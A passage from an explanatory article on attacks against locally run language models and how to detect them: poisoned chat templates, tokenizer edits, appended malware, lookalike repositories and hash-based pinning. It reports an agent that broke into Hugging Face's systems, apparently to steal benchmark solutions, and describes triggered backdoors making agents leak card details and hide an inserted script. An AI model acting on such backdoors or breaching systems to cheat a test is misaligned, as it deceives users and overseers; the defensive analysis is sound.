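The team tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 simple factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

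| Model family | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Together they cut the largest Llama model's accuracy to 0.2%. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood, and a reader who didn't know the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

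Another altered template made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker in their answers. They did so 90% of the time when the template called for a visible address, 81% when it called for one hidden in a comment and 67% when it called for an encoded one. In the other three conditions, no model produced the address.

Changing the runtime doesn't help. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, another program for servers. The success rates differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average, because each runtime executed the same template before the model received any input.

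The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. The team gave a poisoned model to browser-use, a free program that operates a web browser, and asked it to buy two items in a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server before filling in the form, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. In a similar test with OpenHands, a programming agent, the agent responded to an everyday request from the developer by adding a hostile script to the web page it was building, and it didn't mention the script when it explained its changes.

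These demonstrations used only a few trials each, but the team also ran 3,868 agent tasks from two standard benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded 60.9% of the time with Mistral-8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B. The rate for Qwen3-8B was lower, at 19.2%, but most of the failed attacks failed because the model stayed on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, not because it detected the attack. Without the trigger, the success rate did not exceed 0.8% for any model.

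The benchmarks come with defences against hostile instructions in emails and web pages, such as marking outside text as untrusted. These had almost no effect on this attack, because the template's text arrives as a system message. On the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, adding a warning to the prompt reduced the attack's success with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

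Running templates in a sandbox is meant to stop them from running harmful code on the user's computer. A 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, which makes llama.cpp available to Python programs, let a template run any code there until version 0.2.72 fixed it. A sandbox doesn't stop a poisoned template, because the template uses only conditions and text, as legitimate templates do.

A better defence is to extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it with the one in the original publisher's repository. Quantization doesn't need to change the template, so this check works on quantized models, where comparing whole files doesn't. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for it, but they consider the method impractical at scale because many people edit templates for good reasons and the check would flag every edit. Someone with a few models at home can reasonably read a few changed lines.

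Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, about their findings. Neither had committed to a fix when the team wrote its paper. Templates can also be used for defense. A template with safety instructions, combined with a similar system prompt, raised the models' refusal of malicious requests by 12.5% on average.

### The tokenizer

A model outputs a series of numbers, which the runtime turns into text using the tokenizer's vocabulary. If an attacker changes the text for one number, the user sees the new text wherever the model produces that number, even though the model's computation hasn't changed.

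Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, demonstrated this in May for the security company HiddenLayer by changing one entry at a time. One edit sent every web address the model wrote through another server. Another turned a harmless command into one that deletes a file of secrets. A third attached an extra command to each of the model's tool calls and leaked the machine's passwords and keys. The attacker's server also sent back an instruction that kept the model from mentioning the extra command.

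The attack works on models stored as safetensors, GGUF or ONNX. It also survives fine-tuning, which doesn't normally rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from a tampered one inherit the change.

NVIDIA points out in a post on a similar weakness that tokenizer files are plain text and easy to edit. Each piece of text should correspond to its own unique number, but common loading software doesn't check this. Such a check would probably miss Divyanshu's edits, because the replacement text can also be unique.

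Divyanshu demonstrates the attack but doesn't report success rates. Unlike template backdoors, the attack has no trigger, so the altered text appears every time, and a user who looks at the exact commands an agent has run can see it. In the file-deletion example, the substituted command even appeared in the model's report. The vocabulary should also normally match the original publisher's, even after quantization, so comparing the two would reveal a changed entry.

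### Bytes after the last tensor

An attacker can also add data that the runtime never uses. In a safetensors file, the first eight bytes give the length of the header, and the header lists where each tensor starts and ends. The loader checks that the tensors follow one another without gaps and that the last one ends exactly where the file ends. These checks prevent anyone from hiding a second file inside the first. If the header takes up 1,000 bytes and the tensors 5,000, the file must be exactly 6,008 bytes long, or the loader rejects it.

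Unlike the safetensors loader, GGUF runtimes accept files with extra data at the end. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that its table of tensors points to. They ignore anything after the last tensor and don't warn about it, so an attacker can append a whole program. A runtime could reject such files, because the table contains enough information to calculate where the file should end.

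The appended program can't start by itself. Something else has to copy it out of the model file and run it.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

In November 2026, someone used a chat template to carry an attack. Düzgün, who publishes on the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

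One account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected soon. The other two held "uncensored" models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. Their chat templates were clean at first, so the program had no way to start.

On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates so that each answer began with a command for the user to run. Pasting the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program steals browser passwords, looks for cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and takes pictures with the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency for the attacker when the computer is idle.

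The delay made the models harder to catch, because someone who checked only the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. People who kept an early download had the hidden program but not the text that activates it.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and put another copy on the Ollama library. When a question started in a very common way, the model's template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. This affects only people who have connected the model to an agent with PowerShell access. Researchers could not recover the later part of the attack.

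By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads, 1,946 from Mir2k and 482 from timdedid. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but he acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably much lower. Some of those who downloaded Mir2k's models never had the armed template, and the rest would have been infected only if they pasted in an odd command that appeared above every answer.

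Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, but it is fairer to compare them with the 572,184 chat templates that Düzgün's scan examined, which gives about one in 114,000. Their downloads are also few compared with the 7.5 million for the original Qwen3.8-27B. Someone who picks a well-known model from an established converter is very unlikely to encounter this kind of attack, but the risk is higher for people who look for "uncensored" models from new accounts.

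An earlier search, described in Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, found no malicious templates in about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. Most templates were copies of one another, and only about 50 distinct ones needed a closer look. To save time, Hodgkinson read only roughly the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the metadata is, so his scan could not have detected a program at the end of the file.

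Neither count gives the true number of malicious models, because both researchers looked for particular patterns in public repositories and did not examine the weights for backdoors. But Düzgün's result shows that attackers have begun to use what Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory.

ThreatRoundup's main advice is never to run a command that a model suggests without understanding it. It also recommends keeping agents with shell access off any machine that holds real accounts. Users of llama.cpp can supply a template they have reviewed, which the program uses instead of the one in the model file.

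### What scanners catch and miss

The best-known scanner for model files is picklescan, a free program that reads a pickle's instructions without running them and looks for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones. It catches direct attacks, such as a pickle that opens a command line, but it can miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list and attacks in files it can't read properly. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickles were deliberately broken near the end. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so the harmful code ran before the error appeared. Picklescan hadn't marked the files as unsafe, a flaw its developers have since fixed.

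Picklescan can't detect attacks outside pickle files. The second model in the JFrog case contained no weights, so Picklescan had nothing to examine. Hugging Face's wider set of scans also missed the poisoned templates in several GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded as a test and later removed.

Antivirus software should in theory recognise an ordinary Windows program at the end of a model, but Mir2k's files triggered no alert. In one, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes would find nothing suspicious. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners look for.

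Newer tools cover some of these gaps. Düzgün's gguf-radar checks templates and looks for data after the last tensor, both without running anything. It can also build a clean copy of the file with the same weights. That copy has a new digest, so its owner can no longer check it against the digest the converter published.

Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs look for templates that search the user's message for a specific phrase and then add a system instruction. This check would have caught both poisoned files they examined, but an attacker who expects it can encode the phrase or spread the condition over several parts of the template. Comparing the template with the original publisher's version is harder to evade, because even disguised code appears as an unexplained addition.

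## How do people end up with a different model from the one they wanted?

Comparing a download with the publisher's version only helps if the user has found the right publisher. Most people find a model by its name, which points to whatever files its current owner has put there. A user can therefore choose a name that looks right but isn't, or request the right name and still receive the wrong files.

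On Hugging Face, each model is a repository in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Whenever the owner saves changes, Git records a *commit*, a snapshot of the repository identified by a hash. A *branch* is a label that moves to the newest commit. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a program loading a model by name alone gets the latest version. The same line of code can therefore load different weights from one week to the next.

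### Lookalike accounts

In May 2026, an account named Open-OSS published a Hugging Face repository with the same name as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's document. The main addition was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

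The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository.

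The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits, which is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, and nobody knows how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

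HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Their names included those of well-known model families, and five also included "GGUF", so the attacker was probably targeting people who run models locally.

A second campaign imitated small test versions of Alibaba's older Qwen2 model. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's findings. Starting in September 2026, seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories aimed at people who run servers with graphics cards. The attack worked only if the user had enabled trust_remote_code.

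The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads between them, and one of them, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 by 28 October. It contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not detect the threat.

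Pluto warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infection. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests a modest number of victims. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

Removing such repositories helps only for a while. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first wave, and 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

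Copies of a malicious model can also remain on one hub after another has disabled it. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün had found. The copy in the Ollama library was still there that day, with 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The German site identified the copy without downloading the model, by requesting its manifest and checking that the model file's SHA-256 digest matched the one in Düzgün's analysis.

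### Abandoned account names

A model's name can also come under someone else's control. Unit 42 found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name. The new owner could then recreate the old models' names and upload different files under them. Programs that still used the old names would download those files.

If the original owner simply deletes the account, programs that load its models by name stop working at first, which warns their users. The change is harder to notice if the owner moved the models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model under it, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model without any interruption.

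Unit 42 tested this on two large cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI marked the models that Google had verified would work there, and some of these belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they could run commands inside the container that hosted it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine running the model.

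Unit 42 found models with reusable names on Kaggle, another Google service, and references to such models in thousands of open-source projects. This gives attackers an opportunity, but Unit 42 does not report that anyone has used it maliciously.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. This protects Vertex customers but not someone following an old tutorial at home. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Hugging Face still lets others register deleted account names. Large publishers rarely delete their accounts, so their current models are unlikely targets. Old scripts that refer to small, forgotten accounts are more exposed.

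### A missing folder with a public name

In the transformers library, the usual loading function accepts either a folder on the user's computer or a name on Hugging Face, and both can have the form "checkpoints/some-model". The library loads the model from the folder if it exists, and otherwise looks on Hugging Face for an account called "checkpoints".

The security company Checkmarx calls the resulting attack *model confusion*. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* explains that developers often keep their own models in folders with predictable names. Their code works on their own machines, but when someone without the folder runs it, it may download a model from whoever owns the account that matches the folder's name. If that is an attacker, the user gets the attacker's model, and the attacker's code can also run if trust_remote_code is on.

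Small differences in how a developer writes the location decide whether this can happen.

| Location in the code | Where the library looks |
|---|---|
| checkpoints/some-model | The local folder, then Hugging Face |
| ./checkpoints/some-model | The local folder only |
| another-directory/checkpoints/some-model | The local folder only, because names on Hugging Face have two parts |
| checkpoints/some-model, with local_files_only set to True | Files already on the computer only |

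Checkmarx found an official code sample from a Fortune 500 company that tried to load a model from "checkpoints", but the company had not included the model. The sample also had trust_remote_code turned on. The account name "checkpoints" was available, so the researchers registered it and showed that running the sample would execute their code. The company fixed the sample within a day. Another large company's code used "outputs" in the same way.

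Checkmarx registered several such names to keep them from attackers and reported the problem to Hugging Face in October 2025. Other people already owned names such as "pretrained", "output" and "tmp". Checkmarx saw no malicious activity from these owners but could not tell why they had registered the names.

The best fix is to write the folder's full path or start a relative path with "./". Setting the environment variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 1 stops Hugging Face's libraries from contacting the hub, so a missing folder produces an error instead of a download.

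### Tags and branches that move

A user can choose the right account and still receive changed content under the same name. Most such changes are ordinary maintenance, but the Mir2k attacker maliciously changed the chat templates four days after creating the repositories.

In Ollama, a tag such as "8b" is not a fixed version. Ludwig (2026), in *Managing Ollama Models*, notes that publishers reuse tags after correcting quantization errors, so a new download can replace the weights under the same name. When a user pulls a model (Ollama's term for downloading or updating it), Ollama fetches the tag's current manifest, downloads any pieces whose digests differ from the local ones, and then verifies the digests. This check shows that the download matches the current manifest, but not that the model is the same one the user tested earlier.

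Sometimes a label is ambiguous from the start. *Site problem for ollama pull*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, concerns a repository with "V6" in its name that held both version 5 and version 6 of a model. Each version had a file labeled Q8_0, an 8-bit quantization format. The repository's page offered an Ollama command that included only the repository's name and the label. A user who ran it noticed that the manifest listed version 5.

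Another participant compared the digests of the model files by requesting three manifests, without downloading the 36.9 GB files themselves. The label Q8_0 and the full filename of version 5 led to the same digest, while the full filename of version 6 led to a different one. Using the full filename as the tag therefore selected the right version.

Nobody in the thread could say why the label selected version 5. Nothing suggests an attack, and every digest check would have passed, because Ollama would have received exactly the file listed in the manifest. The participant suggested that Hugging Face report an error when a label matches several files. Automatically choosing the newest file would still rely on a rule that users can't see.

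### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder inside the hub might be able to change a model without taking over its publisher's account. In July 2026, an AI agent system got far enough into Hugging Face to make this a serious question. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the activity inside the company's systems to 11–13 July, about two and a half days.

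Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It went further for its container images and published packages, saying it had verified that they were clean.

Later that month the company published a timeline based on about 17,600 recovered actions. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the security benchmarks ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face said the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. It believes the agent was trying to cheat on a test by stealing the solutions.

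The intrusion went well beyond those five datasets. Dubach lists an internal database, production clusters, some of the company's source-code repositories and a stored secret containing 136 keys. The agent also obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, but Dubach warns that this doesn't prove the agent couldn't have made one.

Hugging Face says no public model was changed. This is plausible because altering models would not have helped the agent with its apparent goal of finding test solutions. But the claim rests on the company's own investigation, which outside forensic specialists supported, and outsiders cannot confirm it for each of the millions of models on the site. Users who recorded their models' digests before 11 July can check those models themselves. A digest that still matches rules out a lasting change to that file.

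Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. This matters most for publishers, since anyone with a publisher's write-access token can upload files under that publisher's name.

### How to pin a model

Pinning replaces the movable name with an identifier that belongs to one particular version. On Hugging Face, this takes four steps:

1. Find the account through a link on the publisher's own website. Search results and the trending list are less reliable.
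2. Open the repository's list of commits and copy the full hash, which has 40 characters, of the version to use.
3. Pass the hash to the loading function through its revision setting, as in `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName", revision="full commit hash")`. Using the name of a branch, such as "main", would not pin anything.
4. Record the hash and the date, along with the SHA-256 digests of the model files.

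Unit 42 recommends pinning by commit as a defence against reused names. If a stranger takes over an abandoned account and the new repository lacks the pinned commit, loading fails with an error. If the stranger has copied the original history, the pinned commit still contains the original files.

Ollama users have a less direct method. Ludwig's tutorial, from August 2026, describes pulling models only by tag. Whether Ollama also accepts a digest in place of the tag is unclear, so a careful user should assume that a pull can bring something new and compare the model before and after:

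1. Run `ollama list` and write down the model's ID.
2. Save a copy of the manifest, which Ollama keeps in the "manifests" part of its model folder.
3. Give the installed model a second name with `ollama cp`. Ollama normally deletes pieces that no manifest lists once a pull has succeeded, and the second name keeps the old version available without using more disk space.
4. Pull the model and compare the IDs. If the ID has changed, compare the two manifests to see whether the weights, the template or only a smaller piece such as the licence is different.

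The ID is a digest shortened to 12 characters, which is enough to notice an ordinary update. The full digests in the manifest are safer against deliberate substitution, because an attacker with a good graphics card could search the roughly 280 trillion possible IDs in hours.

Someone who wants a fixed version from the start can download a GGUF file from a pinned commit on Hugging Face and import it into Ollama. Ollama then loads the weights from that file, regardless of what any hub tag points to.

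For important systems, Unit 42 recommends keeping an internal copy of the model. An organisation downloads the pinned version, scans and tests it, and stores it on a server that only a few people can change. Its programs load models from that server, with access to the public hub turned off. This also protects the organisation if the publisher deletes the repository. According to Checkmarx, Hugging Face's security team also suggests that large organisations use the hub's paid enterprise service to restrict downloads to approved models. Home users can get much the same protection by keeping a copy of the model on a backup drive and a text file of digests.

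Pinning keeps the chosen version, even if it was a bad choice. Someone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have kept a malicious script, and the script's behaviour could still have changed because it fetched its commands from another site.

### What pinning costs

A pinned model no longer receives corrections. If the person who converted a model fixes a faulty quantization or chat template and publishes the fix under the same tag, it reaches only people who pull the tag again, and those who pinned the old version keep the fault. When a hub such as Hugging Face disables a malicious model, internal copies remain until somebody finds and deletes them.

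With pinning, someone therefore has to keep checking for new versions, find out what changed, test the new files and move the pin. Keeping the old version until the tests are finished also takes disk space, and two complete versions of the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B need about 35 GB.

How often to do this depends on how the model is used. For a chatbot on a laptop, checking every few months is probably enough, because an old quantization error is mostly a nuisance. If the model controls a shell, it makes sense to check more often for announced problems but wait longer before adopting a routine update. Düzgün published his findings five days after the first Mir2k repositories appeared, so a user who waited a week before adopting any new model would have avoided those repositories.

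## How does storing files under their own hash work, and what does it guarantee?

Ollama, Hugging Face's libraries and Docker also use digests to organise the models they have downloaded. This is *content-addressed storage*, in which a program finds a file by its digest instead of by a name someone chose. A file in such a store is called a *blob*, and its name is its digest.

To save a file, the program computes the file's digest and uses it as the name. If two models use the same weights or licence text, those files have the same digest, so the store needs only one copy. Anyone can check a stored file by hashing it again. If the result differs from the file's name, the file does not contain the content that the name identifies.

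### How hard SHA-256 is to fool

SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Comparing two digests shows whether the files are identical but not how much they differ, because correcting a typo in the metadata changes the digest as thoroughly as planting a backdoor does.

There are 2^256 possible digests, or about 10^77, and many more possible files. Different files with the same digest must therefore exist, but finding them is impractical.

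An intruder would need to try about 2^256 altered files to replace a publisher's weights without changing the digest, because each altered file has one chance in 2^256 of matching.

A dishonest publisher has an easier task because they can choose both the harmless file shown to reviewers and the harmful one substituted later. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^256 of having the same hash. With n = 2^128 there are about 2^255 pairs, which gives a 40% chance of at least one match. At 10^21 tries per second, the roughly 2^128 tries needed would take about 11 billion years.

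These estimates assume that nobody finds a shortcut through the function's design. Researchers found one for SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit digests, and in 2017 produced two different PDF files with the same digest. The 40-character commit hashes on Hugging Face are SHA-1 hashes. The known shortcut helps only someone who prepares both files, and current versions of Git check for signs of it. The shortcut is still a good reason to record the SHA-256 digests of the model files as well as the commit hash.

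### How one digest covers a whole model

A model usually consists of several blobs, and the manifest lists them. On docs.rs, the source code of *anamnesis 0.6.5*, an independent library for reading model files, includes a real manifest for Ollama's llama3.2:1b, a small model from Meta. That manifest lists four blobs.

| Piece | Size in bytes | First digits of the SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a GGUF file) | 1,321,082,688 | 74701a8c |
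| Chat template | 1,429 | 966de95c |
| Licence | 7,711 | fcc5a6be |
| Configuration | 485 | 4f659a1e |

The manifest is about 700 characters long and has its own digest. If someone changes one word of the template, the template's digest changes. The manifest must then list the new digest, which changes the manifest's digest too. The manifest's 64-character digest therefore identifies the exact contents of all 1.3 GB, including the small pieces.

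The manifest's digest covers both the weights and the separate template. If someone records only the weights' digest, an attacker could change the template and the recorded digest would still match.

A commit hash on Hugging Face works similarly. It covers a list of the repository's files and their hashes. For a large file, the repository holds a small text file called a *pointer*, which contains the SHA-256 digest of the real file. Because the commit hash covers the pointer, it also fixes the contents of the weights.

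### A download in Ollama

When a user pulls llama3.2:1b, Ollama goes through these steps:

1. It completes the name. In Ollama's source code for version 0.5.13, from March 2025, the default hub is registry.ollama.ai, the default owner is "library" and the default tag is "latest".
2. It fetches the manifest for that name from the hub and reads the digests.
3. It downloads any blobs that the local store doesn't already have. In the store, each blob's file name is "sha256-" followed by the digest. The manifest has a colon in place of the hyphen, but Windows doesn't allow colons in file names.
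4. It displays "verifying sha256 digest" while it hashes the downloaded blobs and compares the results with the manifest.
5. It saves the manifest as manifests/registry.ollama.ai/library/llama3.2/1b.

To run the model, Ollama follows the same path from name to manifest to blobs. The model's name appears only in the manifest's location, so a second name for the same model needs no extra copy of the weights.

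One of Ollama's storage packages can also look up a model by its digest, using a name followed by "@" and the digest, according to its documentation (pkg.go.dev, *blob*, 2025). The documentation only describes lookups in the local store, so `ollama pull` may not accept the same form.

### The Hugging Face cache

Hugging Face's Python library keeps each repository it downloads in a separate folder. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, llama.cpp now uses the same layout. The main parts of each folder are:

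- **refs**, with a small text file for each branch or tag that contains a commit hash
- **snapshots**, with one folder per commit, in which the files have their ordinary names
- **blobs**, with the actual contents

The files in a snapshot are normally *symbolic links*, small entries that point to a blob. To load the "main" version of a model, a program reads the commit hash from refs, opens the matching snapshot and follows the links. In Hugging Face's example, the README changed between two commits but the weights didn't. Both snapshots link to the same 321 MB blob, so the weights are stored on disk only once.

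Large files use their SHA-256 digest as their name. Smaller files that Git tracks directly, which usually include config.json, use a 40-character SHA-1 hash instead. Git adds a short header to the content before hashing it, so an ordinary SHA-1 program will give a different result even when the file is intact.

Windows often doesn't allow symbolic links by default. Without them, the library puts ordinary files in the snapshots folder and doesn't use the blobs folder. Users can still hash the files, but the file names no longer contain the expected hash.

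### Xet's smaller pieces

Hugging Face has been moving large files on its servers from Git LFS to a system called Xet. Git LFS stores each version of a file whole, so correcting one sentence in the template of a 17.6 GB GGUF file means storing another 17.6 GB. Xet divides files into chunks and stores each distinct chunk once.

*XET* (Denis, 2026), an independent specification of the protocol, describes how a program decides where to cut a file into chunks. The program moves through the file byte by byte and keeps a running 64-bit hash of the recent bytes. It cuts wherever 16 particular bits of that hash are all zero, which happens by chance about once every 65,536 bytes. Every chunk except the last must be at least 8 KiB long, and no chunk may exceed 128 KiB.

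Because the cuts depend on the content, they move with it. If the corrected sentence is longer than the old one, everything after it shifts, but the later cuts soon fall between the same bytes as before. The 17.6 GB file has roughly 270,000 chunks, and the correction would probably change only a few of them. If Xet cut at fixed intervals instead, nearly every later chunk would change.

Xet hashes each chunk with BLAKE3, another hash function. It then hashes the chunk hashes in small groups, and repeats this on the results until a single hash remains. A final hashing step gives the file's Xet hash. This has the same length as the file's SHA-256 digest but a different value, so comparing the two can't verify the file.

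A user who recorded a file's SHA-256 digest before the move to Xet can still use it. According to Hugging Face's *xet documentation*, people who upload a file to the hub through Xet should commit a Git LFS pointer with the file's SHA-256 digest.

### Models as Docker artifacts

Docker makes software for running programs in containers, which are packages that include everything a program needs. Its Model Runner, which runs models locally, uses a packaging format from the Open Container Initiative (OCI). Ollama's manifests have much the same structure.

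Docker's example manifest for a Gemma 3 model lists a 372-byte configuration, a 2.49 GB GGUF file and a licence. Model Runner identifies the model by the digest of the whole manifest, so the ID changes if any piece changes.

Container images usually pack their files into compressed archives. An archive also records file names and modification times, so two archives of the same file can have different digests. Docker stores each model file raw, without a name or date, so identical files always have identical digests. Docker also says that compression would save little space and that a runtime can read an uncompressed file directly from disk.

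Ollama's llama3.2:1b blob is also a raw GGUF file, and Hugging Face computes its SHA-256 digests from the raw file too, so the same GGUF file has the same digest in all three systems. A user can take a digest from one hub and search for it on another, much as KIberblick did when it found the malicious GGUF model in the Ollama library.

### When the tools check

Checking a file's hash during a download can catch a damaged or substituted file before the user runs it. To catch a later change on disk, a program has to hash the file again, either when it loads the model or when the user asks.

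When Ollama downloads a new blob, its storage package accepts it only if both the size and the digest match the expected values, according to pkg.go.dev. The documentation describes no such check when Ollama reads the blob later. The package was still part of Ollama in February 2026, as pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026) shows.

Pulling the model again probably wouldn't reveal a changed blob either. Ollama doesn't download a blob again if it already has a file whose name matches the manifest, and the name still matches if someone alters the blob without renaming it.

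Hugging Face's library has worked differently, as *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows for a version from before release 1.0. For an ordinary download, the library gets the file's size and hash from the server, downloads the file and checks only the size. It then names the blob after the server's hash without computing the hash itself. This catches an incomplete download, but not a file of the right length with the wrong contents. The encrypted connection makes it difficult to tamper with the file in transit, but doesn't protect against damage on the server or the user's disk.

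Once a file is in the cache, that version of the library returns its location without hashing it. If the user has also pinned a commit, the library doesn't contact the hub. The only existing files it hashes are large ones in a user's own download folder that it has no record of downloading. It hashes these to check whether they are current.

For Xet downloads, Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires programs to reject data of the wrong length but mentions no hash check. A program could add one by hashing the chunks and recomputing the file's Xet hash.

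Users can run a full check themselves with `hf cache verify`, a command described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. It compares local files, in the cache or an ordinary folder, with the checksums on the hub, and it can check a particular commit. By default, it only warns about missing or extra files, but two options turn those warnings into errors. Extra files are worth checking because one could be a script that was never part of the model.

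Docker's description of its format doesn't specify when Model Runner checks digests. Other software for the format can check them during a download. For example, docs.rs' *oci-client 0.17.0* hashes the data as it arrives and reports an error if the digest doesn't match, but nothing shows that Model Runner uses this library.

| Tool | During download | When loading | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
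| Ollama | Size and SHA-256 digest | No check described | A general SHA-256 program |
| Hugging Face library before 1.0, ordinary download | Size only | Returns cached files without hashing them | `hf cache verify` |
| Hugging Face library before 1.0, Xet download | Length; no hash check described | Returns cached files without hashing them | `hf cache verify` |
| Docker Model Runner | No check described | No check described | A general SHA-256 program |

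One likely reason not to check the hash at every start is that checking is slow. Runtimes often read parts of the file only as they need them, but SHA-256 has to process every byte. At 500 MB per second, a 40 GB file takes 80 seconds. A change proposed to Hugging Face's software on GitHub (2026) gives a rate of about 280–310 MB per second for processors without special SHA instructions, so the same file would take them more than two minutes.

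Users can also test their own runtime by timing it. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so it can't divide the work among several processor cores. If a SHA-256 program needs 80 seconds to hash a model and the runtime answers its first question after 10, the runtime almost certainly hasn't hashed the whole file.

### Checking a model by hand

The llama3.2:1b model is a convenient example because its weights are small. To check them in Ollama:

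1. Find Ollama's model folder. It is normally `.ollama/models` in the user's home folder, unless the setting OLLAMA_MODELS gives another location. On Linux, Ollama may run as a system service and keep its models in `/usr/share/ollama/.ollama/models`.
2. Open the file `manifests/registry.ollama.ai/library/llama3.2/1b` in a text editor.
3. Find the entry whose type ends in "image.model" and copy its digest. In the manifest above, this is `74701a8c35f6c8d9a4b91f3f3497643001d63e0c7a84e085bed452548fa88d45`. A newer version of the model may have a different one.
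4. In the "blobs" folder, find the file named "sha256-" followed by that digest, and check that its size matches the manifest.
5. Hash the file with `sha256sum` on Linux, `shasum -a 256` on macOS or `Get-FileHash` in PowerShell on Windows, giving the file's name after the command.
6. Compare all 64 digits with the file name. Capital and small letters are equivalent.

At 500 MB per second, this takes less than three seconds. The template and configuration blobs take almost no time, so they are worth checking too. Finally, the user can hash the manifest and record the result. Its first 12 digits should match the ID that `ollama list` shows.

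Some manifests don't have an "image.model" entry. Ollama's *manifest* (2025) describes a newer form that stores each tensor as a separate blob, so the user has to check every blob on the list.

If a digest doesn't match, the user should keep the file in case someone needs to examine it, and download a new copy to an empty folder. Failing disks cause mismatches more often than attacks do, but the file alone may not show which was the cause.

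### Where the expected digest comes from

A blob's hash can match its name even if the blob isn't the file the user downloaded. Someone who can write to the store can add an altered file under its own correct digest and edit the manifest to point to it, and every blob will still pass the check.

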